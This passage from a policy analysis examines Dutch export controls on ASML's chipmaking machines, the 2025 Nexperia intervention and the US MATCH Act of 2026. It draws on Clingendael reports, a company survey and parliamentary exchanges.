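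Working in a coalition is quicker than waiting for 27 governments to agree, and it lets countries with few specialists adopt rules that others have worked out. Its members would also share the blame if China retaliated. Under the plan, national governments keep the power to license exports, as both the Netherlands and Sweden wanted when they responded to the Commission's January 2024 proposals for closer coordination.

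The report also warns against imposing controls too soon. Controls on a young industry can scare off investors, foreign researchers and customers before it has any product worth protecting. They also cut the contacts through which Europeans learn how advanced their rivals are. The report therefore recommends separate rules for quantum computing, communication and sensing, which are at different stages of development. It also recommends keeping controls meant to preserve an economic lead separate from weapons controls, on which governments broadly agree. The Dutch chip controls of 2023 had mixed the two.

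In October 2024 the government announced national controls on certain semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing technologies, in force from 1 December, according to Global Trade Alert (2024), a database of trade measures.

### What a coalition would have changed for ASML

The Netherlands is the only EU country that makes lithography machines, but a coalition on lithography could also have included Germany, where Zeiss makes ASML's optics, and Belgium, where IMEC is based. American officials would then have had to persuade three governments, and China would have had to spread any retaliation over three economies. The Netherlands might have got better terms, such as a say in which machines the controls covered or a promise that American equipment makers would face equal limits.

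The legal mechanism would have added little, because Articles 9 and 10 help governments spread export controls rather than resist them. If Germany had copied the Dutch list, ASML's shipments from the Netherlands would have needed the same licence as before. The main practical gain would have been on second-hand machines, since a German chip factory would then have needed a licence to sell a used immersion machine to China. No European coalition could have stopped Washington from lowering the de minimis threshold to zero, because that was a change to American law.

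A lack of political will is a further obstacle. France and Germany showed little interest in a joint debate on ASML in 2022. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues note that eastern and Nordic members rely on American protection and tend to accommodate Washington. In their view, Europeans will be better able to resist American pressure on technology once they depend less on the United States for defence.

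Calcara and Doppen (2026), in a policy brief for the Brussels research centre CSDS, warn that diverging national controls could fragment the EU's single market and weaken its leverage over major powers. A coalition that moves first creates this divergence, at least until the others catch up. The two-step plan is still better than leaving the Netherlands on its own, but it depends on the second step following quickly.

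### The Netherlands between two powers

By 2025 Clingendael's researchers saw the United States as a source of risk as well as warnings. Xiaoxue Martin, Tobias Koster and Raoul Bunskoek wrote the Dutch chapter of *Quest for Strategic Autonomy* (2025), published by the European Think Tank Network on China. They describe Dutch-American relations under the second Trump administration as openly strained, with much less contact between the two governments. The Dutch parliament had begun to worry about American cloud services, and the government was preparing for scenarios in which American military support faltered.

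Chip machines made up almost a quarter of Dutch exports to the United States in 2024 and were also prominent among the 23.8 billion euros of goods the Netherlands sold to China. The US government wanted fewer of the machines to go to China, while the Chinese government wanted the sales to continue. The Dutch government tried to limit the damage by calling its controls "surgical" and country-neutral, although they mainly affected ASML's exports to China.

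The paper calls ASML the Netherlands' "most important bargaining chip", but it mostly describes others bargaining over the company and gives no example of the Dutch government obtaining anything in return for restricting its exports.

The chapter also describes Dutch China policy as consistent for five years under the motto of 2019, which seems to contradict the "profound change" described in the June 2024 article. The motto had survived two changes of government, but the chapter acknowledges that the balance within it had moved towards protection. Because the motto fits both the sale of DUV machines in 2021 and their restriction in 2024, it is a poor guide to what a government will do next. The chapter predicted that the Netherlands would work increasingly through the EU, which The Hague regards as the most important forum for China policy.

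### What companies know about economic security

Governments can restrict exports by law, but they depend on companies to find weak suppliers or protect company data. Clingendael's *Triple transition* (February 2024) drew on discussions and interviews with ten Dutch companies and business organisations to argue for more regular exchanges between them and the government. Clingendael's *Exploring Economic Security Toolkits* (2025) then compared how countries combine protection, promotion and partnership, and called for more coherent policy.

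The economics ministry next asked the institute to survey companies. *How Dutch companies deal with economic security* (Okano-Heijmans, van der Laan and Houtkamp, 2025) reports the results from firms that work on sensitive technologies or provide vital services such as drinking water. Between 16 May and 8 July 2025, 90 companies started the questionnaire and 67 finished it. The researchers kept the answers from unfinished questionnaires, so the number of respondents differs from question to question.

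Fifty-four per cent of 80 companies said they were familiar with the term "economic security". The questionnaire then gave the ministry's definition, roughly the resilience of the economy and of companies to risks from international business and geopolitics. After reading it, 87 per cent of 72 companies saw risks or challenges for themselves, though a majority was likely with so broad a definition.

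In the survey, 61 per cent of companies were worried about supply chains, but only 38 per cent had done anything about them. For investments, mergers and acquisitions, the figures were 32 and 19 per cent. Slightly more companies had acted on cybersecurity (68 per cent) than felt vulnerable (65 per cent). Two-thirds of companies named cost as a main barrier.

A third of the companies knew none of the government instruments or support bodies, and no more than a third knew any particular one. About two-thirds therefore knew at least one, so awareness was higher than the policy brief's summary suggests with its statement that only a third know the instruments. Three-quarters of the companies said that a change in the law prompts them to look for information.

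The sample is too small to show small differences reliably. Even if the companies had been randomly selected, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points for the 87 per cent that saw risks and about 11 for the 54 per cent that knew the term. A large majority therefore saw risks, but there is not enough evidence to establish that most such companies know the term. The gap on supply chains, about 17 companies out of 72, is probably real. The gap on data security, where 74 per cent saw risks and 67 per cent had acted, is only about five companies.

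The selection was not random either. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how representative the selection was, because no full list of such companies exists. Business associations helped with the project, and companies already interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond, so awareness among other companies may be lower.

The comparison with Japan, where a similar survey covers 100 companies, also needs care. The authors conclude that Dutch boards pay markedly less attention to geopolitics, because 43 per cent discuss it at least monthly while 89 per cent of Japanese companies do so "always, often or sometimes". But 84 per cent of the Dutch companies discuss it at least quarterly, which could well count as "sometimes". The difference in familiarity with the term, 54 per cent in the Netherlands against 99 per cent in Japan, is much more convincing, and the authors plausibly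 link it to Japan's economic security law of 2022.

The survey provides little information about the chip industry. Only 12 per cent of the participants, about eleven companies, worked in semiconductors, and the published results do not show their answers separately.

### ASML's deliveries to Chinese institutes

In December 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had supplied Chinese organisations with possible military links. According to Techzine's summary, ASML sold a part for chip machines in 2024 to a research institute of CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group. The institute states in its brochures that it houses China's only national laboratory for military chips. On 5 February 2024 ASML also delivered a DUV machine to the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy, which studies quantum sensing, a very precise measurement method that could help detect submarines.

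Rem Korteweg of Clingendael told Nieuwsuur that "there is no doubt that this is sensitive technology." His comment did not address whether the sale was legal. Nieuwsuur could not find out which type of machine the academy had received or whether ASML had needed permission to send it.

ASML would not discuss individual customers. It said it follows all the rules and that the deliveries Nieuwsuur listed were "older, generic parts and materials" that need no licence. It added that a supplier cannot judge whether a Chinese chipmaker should fall under export controls, and that national security is a matter for governments. The foreign ministry called exports to China's defence industry undesirable, but confirmed it does not check products outside the licensing rules.

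ASML's reply is legally reasonable because the Dutch chip controls apply to products rather than customers, so an old part needs no licence even if the buyer works for the Chinese armed forces. The company is less convincing when it suggests that it cannot assess its customers, since anyone could read the institute's brochures. But if the government considers such sales undesirable, it can write a rule against them, as the United States did when it made licences depend on what a factory produces.

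If the machine delivered to Shenzhen was a 1980i, ASML needed no Dutch licence for it in February 2024, and the American rule covered only producers of advanced chips. After the licence change of September 2024, the same sale would have required the Dutch government's approval.

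## Nexperia, ASML and the MATCH Act, late 2025 to December 2026

In September 2025 the Dutch government used emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Within weeks carmakers in Europe, America and Japan were short of parts. Clingendael researchers Rosaline Lantink, Tobias Koster, Xiaoxue Martin and Anouschka Modak compared this case with ASML's in the Dutch chapter of a June 2026 report by the European Think-tank Network on China. They thought the government had handled ASML well and Nexperia badly. By then members of the US Congress had introduced the MATCH Act, which would leave the Netherlands little say over ASML's sales to China.

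### The Nexperia case

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that often cost a few cents each. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. According to the chapter, the Dutch economics ministry began talks with Nexperia in 2023 because it was worried about Zhang's management.

Separately, the US government put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. The list names foreign companies that exporters may supply only with a licence. According to the chapter's timeline, American officials told the Dutch foreign ministry in early 2025 that they would extend the controls to Nexperia unless Zhang left. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, including Nexperia.

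The next day the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law that no minister had used before. He cited poor management and the transfer of crucial technology to China. The order let him block or reverse company decisions he considered harmful. The paper says he "seized control" of the company, but Wingtech remained the owner and normal production could continue.

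On 1 October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Zhang because it found good reason to doubt how he ran the company. That is enough for a suspension but is not a final verdict, so the chapter's timeline goes too far in saying the court ruled that he had to go "due to mismanagement".

China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations on 4 October. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent most of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging. Kleinhans and Lee had warned about this kind of dependence in the collection that Clingendael presented in 2022.

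Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and China agreed to ease the export stop as part of their trade deal. (The chapter dates the deal to November, when the White House published the terms.) Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. Zhang's suspension, which was a matter for the court, stayed in force. The chapter describes the diplomatic conflict with China as unresolved in mid-2026.

### The chapter's four conclusions

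The paper concludes that economic security now extends to simple chips. Dutch policy had mostly tried to stop advanced knowledge from leaking, but a shortage of cheap parts did more immediate damage than any known leak from ASML.

They also conclude that ministries need to understand the government they are dealing with. Karremans did not inform Beijing before he acted, and he thought a far-reaching Chinese response was unlikely. The foreign ministry had taken more care over ASML, with regular talks, open explanations and high-level visits. In 2024 Clingendael researchers called Dutch policy fragmented but did not describe a case in which this did harm. Nexperia comes close to being such a case, because one ministry apparently did not benefit from what another had learned about China.

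The third conclusion is that China is trying to reduce Europe's leverage. The export stop is weak evidence for this. It showed that China had leverage of its own and would use it. The authors report that the stop also caused tension between the Netherlands, the European Commission and other European countries. But Europe's main leverage is that China needs ASML's machines, and the dispute over Nexperia did not change that. Progress by Chinese lithography companies would be better evidence.

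The paper's final argument is that the Dutch government explained itself too late. Officials were at first reluctant to give their reasons in public, so China could present the intervention as an American project. Van der Putten had made a similar complaint in 2023 about the ASML controls.

Clingendael's summary of its report *Fragmented Europe* (2026) says that both cases show how decisions in The Hague and Beijing expose chokepoints. It should have added Washington, which pressed for the controls on ASML and issued its rule on subsidiaries a day before Karremans acted.

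### Did the Dutch balance both sides over ASML?

According to the chapter, the Dutch government successfully balanced American security concerns against its own interests while avoiding strong Chinese retaliation. There is good evidence that China did not retaliate strongly. It was still buying large numbers of ASML's machines years after the first restrictions, and accounted for 33 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025, a figure that member of parliament Michiel Hoogeveen cited in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026).

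It is harder to say how much of this was due to diplomacy. The paper lists China's wish to prevent further restrictions as one of the causes. China risked losing machines it could not replace in the ASML case, whereas it controlled Nexperia's packaging plant and could hurt Europe quickly with modest harm to itself. Better communication might have softened the Chinese response, but the two cases differ too much to show that it would have.

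The claim of success is also much weaker on the American side. The Dutch stopped EUV sales in 2019 and restricted advanced DUV machines in 2023, yet the chapter's own timeline shows that the Americans then demanded limits on maintenance in early 2024. The MATCH Act followed. Dutch concessions gained time and kept some licensing decisions in The Hague, but did not produce a lasting settlement.

### Was there a link to American pressure?

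The chapter's other doubtful claim is about Nexperia. The authors write that China portrayed the intervention as driven solely by Washington, and that reconstructions and court documents later contradicted "the alleged connection". Their endnote cites only a January 2026 report in the newspaper de Volkskrant on a court hearing.

There is evidence against the strongest form of the Chinese version. The ministry's talks with Nexperia began in 2023, well before the American warning, and Nexperia's own managers went to court against Zhang, so the Dutch had their own reasons to act.

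However, this does not rule out American influence, and the chapter's timeline includes an explicit American threat. The Enterprise Chamber's ruling of October 2025 also refers to it. The ruling describes a meeting in June 2025 at which American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to qualify for an exemption. At least one court document therefore supports a connection. (It also suggests a later date than the chapter's "early 2025", unless there was more than one warning.)

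Dutch concerns about Zhang were most likely genuine, and the American threat made them more urgent. The government could have said so openly from the start. Denying any connection was bound to look bad once the ruling became public, which supports the paper's point about explaining decisions.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a separate version on 13 April.

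The first of the bill's two kinds of control applies to all of China and covers "chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and parts that Chinese companies cannot make in large numbers at comparable quality. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets a minimum list of this equipment. For one group of lithography machines, it refers to an existing American control but drops one of the technical parameters, evidently the limit on overlay accuracy. As van Gerven (2026) explains in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, this would ban the export of any immersion DUV machine to China. Existing controls cover only some of these machines.

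The second kind of control applies to particular factories and covers almost any equipment with an American connection, including older machines. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) targets Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Both versions of the bill exempt existing factories in China from the countrywide controls if their owners are based elsewhere, for example in South Korea or Taiwan.

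The MATCH Act also covers servicing, which the House text defines to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Under the House version, ASML would need a licence to do this work at the targeted factories. The Senate version would require officials to refuse those licences.

The controls would reach ASML in several steps. American officials would have to start asking allied governments for matching rules as soon as the bill became law. They would also have to identify the equipment and factories covered, within 90 days under the House version and 60 under the Senate version. Allies would have 240 days to adopt matching rules under the House version, with a possible 60-day extension, and 150 under the Senate version, with a possible 90-day extension. If a country did not do so in time, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's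 exports.

The United States could claim jurisdiction over any foreign machine with any American content, instead of applying the usual 25 per cent de minimis threshold. It could also restrict parts. The House text gives the example of DUV light sources, which ASML makes at its Cymer subsidiary in San Diego. ASML could not easily ignore such an order, even if the Dutch government told it to.

An ally that adopted matching controls could get the American ones lifted. But the House version requires Washington to reimpose them if the ally weakens its rules, including through its "licensing administration policies or practices". This is the biggest change from the October 2023 rule, under which the Netherlands could avoid American controls by requiring a licence and then decide each application itself. To avoid them under the MATCH Act, it would have to decide applications the way Washington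 wanted.

### The case for the bill

Supporters of the MATCH Act say that China should not be able to buy equipment it cannot build. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts also promises to close loopholes for servicing and for particular companies, and to "level the global playing field" for American firms. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* likewise describes the bill's aims as stopping China from getting advanced tools through foreign suppliers and ending a disadvantage for American producers. In 2022 van der Lugt and van der Putten had made the opposite complaint, that American rules put European companies at a disadvantage.

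Congress was also impatient with the Trump administration. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the government had not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024 and had considered loosening them. A law would be harder to trade away in talks with Beijing than a Commerce Department rule.

The security argument is strongest for a ban on servicing. A ban on new sales would limit how far Chinese factories could expand, but the immersion machines they already own would keep running as long as someone maintained them. Refusing maintenance and spare parts could reduce China's production of AI chips much sooner.

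The bill would also affect older chips, although neither version mentions them in its statement of purpose. Factories use immersion machines to make older chips such as 28-nanometre ones, which go into cars and household electronics. The case for restricting these factories is that a machine bought for older chips can also make advanced ones, and that a countrywide rule is easier to enforce than one that depends on what each factory does.

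The MATCH Act would do little about the kind of dangerous dependence on China that the Nexperia affair exposed, although one could cite the affair as a reason to limit China's share of older chips. Nexperia's diodes and transistors do not need immersion lithography, and its weak point was packaging.

### The Dutch objections

In his answers to Hoogeveen on 12 May, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that every country is responsible for its own export controls and that the Netherlands opposes the bill's extraterritorial reach. He also warned that such broad measures could cut chip companies' sales and weaken their market position. The prime minister, Sjoerdsma and another cabinet member had already raised this during the Dutch royal couple's visit to the United States.

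Sjoerdsma pointed out that Dutch controls are "country-neutral" under EU law, and that officials judge each application on its merits. The bill requires a presumption of refusal for China or another policy with the same practical effect. The Netherlands could meet that requirement and keep a neutral rule by refusing every Chinese application, as it has done in practice with EUV. But that would be hard to reconcile with judging each application on its merits.

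Members of parliament twice asked Sjoerdsma whether a servicing ban could force ASML to break its contracts, and he did not answer directly either time. On 15 June he told parliament that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but he would not discuss using any of them (Sjoerdsma, 2026).

He also described a Chinese decree that lets Beijing take countermeasures against foreign organisations that help carry out such rules. ASML could therefore face American penalties if it serviced a machine and Chinese penalties if it refused. Sjoerdsma declined to speculate about what China would do, which may be sensible in public, but after Nexperia the government needs a realistic private assessment of how China might respond.

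IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the Act puts up to 9 billion dollars of ASML's sales at risk. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, which would be some 9.4 billion euros a year at the pace of its record third-quarter sales of 11.7 billion euros. Losing 9 billion dollars of sales would therefore mean losing most of its Chinese business. This is a worst case, since the bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories and its minimum list does not appear to include dry DUV machines. ASML can also bear the loss better than in 2025, because demand for AI chips has raised its sales elsewhere.

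### Pax Silica

On 23 June Sjoerdsma lobbied against the bill in Washington, where he met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes him as mainly irritated after the talks. On the same trip he signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led pact to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and reduce dependence on China. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia were already members.

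The Dutch had attended the launch in December 2025 but waited to join until other Europeans were ready, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The European Commission signed the same day. The cabinet hoped that looking like a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing controls on ASML were enough.

The Clingendael chapter appeared a week later but mentions only Dutch participation in the launch. It lists Pax Silica among partnerships with like-minded countries and does not discuss the tension between joining an American pact and resisting an American bill. It briefly describes the MATCH Act's extraterritorial reach and the government's concern, but does not advise the government how to respond.

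Joining with the Commission was close to the European coordination that Clingendael had recommended in its 2024 report on quantum technology, but it did not stop the bill. By mid-July, lawmakers were moving to add it and two other export control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

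### The bill in late 2026

This made the MATCH Act much more likely to pass, because Congress has approved a defence bill every year for more than half a century. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

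The Dutch government's language became sharper in November. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that in the middle of the month the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He said ASML might be unable to do any business in China. Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that he also said the cabinet was working closely with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass.

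Prime Minister Rob Jetten said the next day that he would raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). He then appeared with President Macron in Paris and called the bill "extremely unwise". France had shown little interest in a European debate on ASML in 2022, so its support was a real change, but it came very late in the American legislative process.

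The Dutch parliament also wrote directly to Congress, arguing that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). This was probably a better argument for an American audience than an appeal to Dutch sovereignty.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the defence bill. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

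Faisal reports that the negotiators had settled on the Senate's 150-day deadline for allies but had softened the rules on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so. How much this helps depends on how often officials grant permission, since refusing nearly every request would have the same effect as a ban.

One of the accompanying measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class AI chips to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. Together, the bills would restrict the AI chips that China can make, buy and rent.

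As of 4 December, congressional leaders were expected to release the text of the defence bill within days. Jetten announced his own direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).
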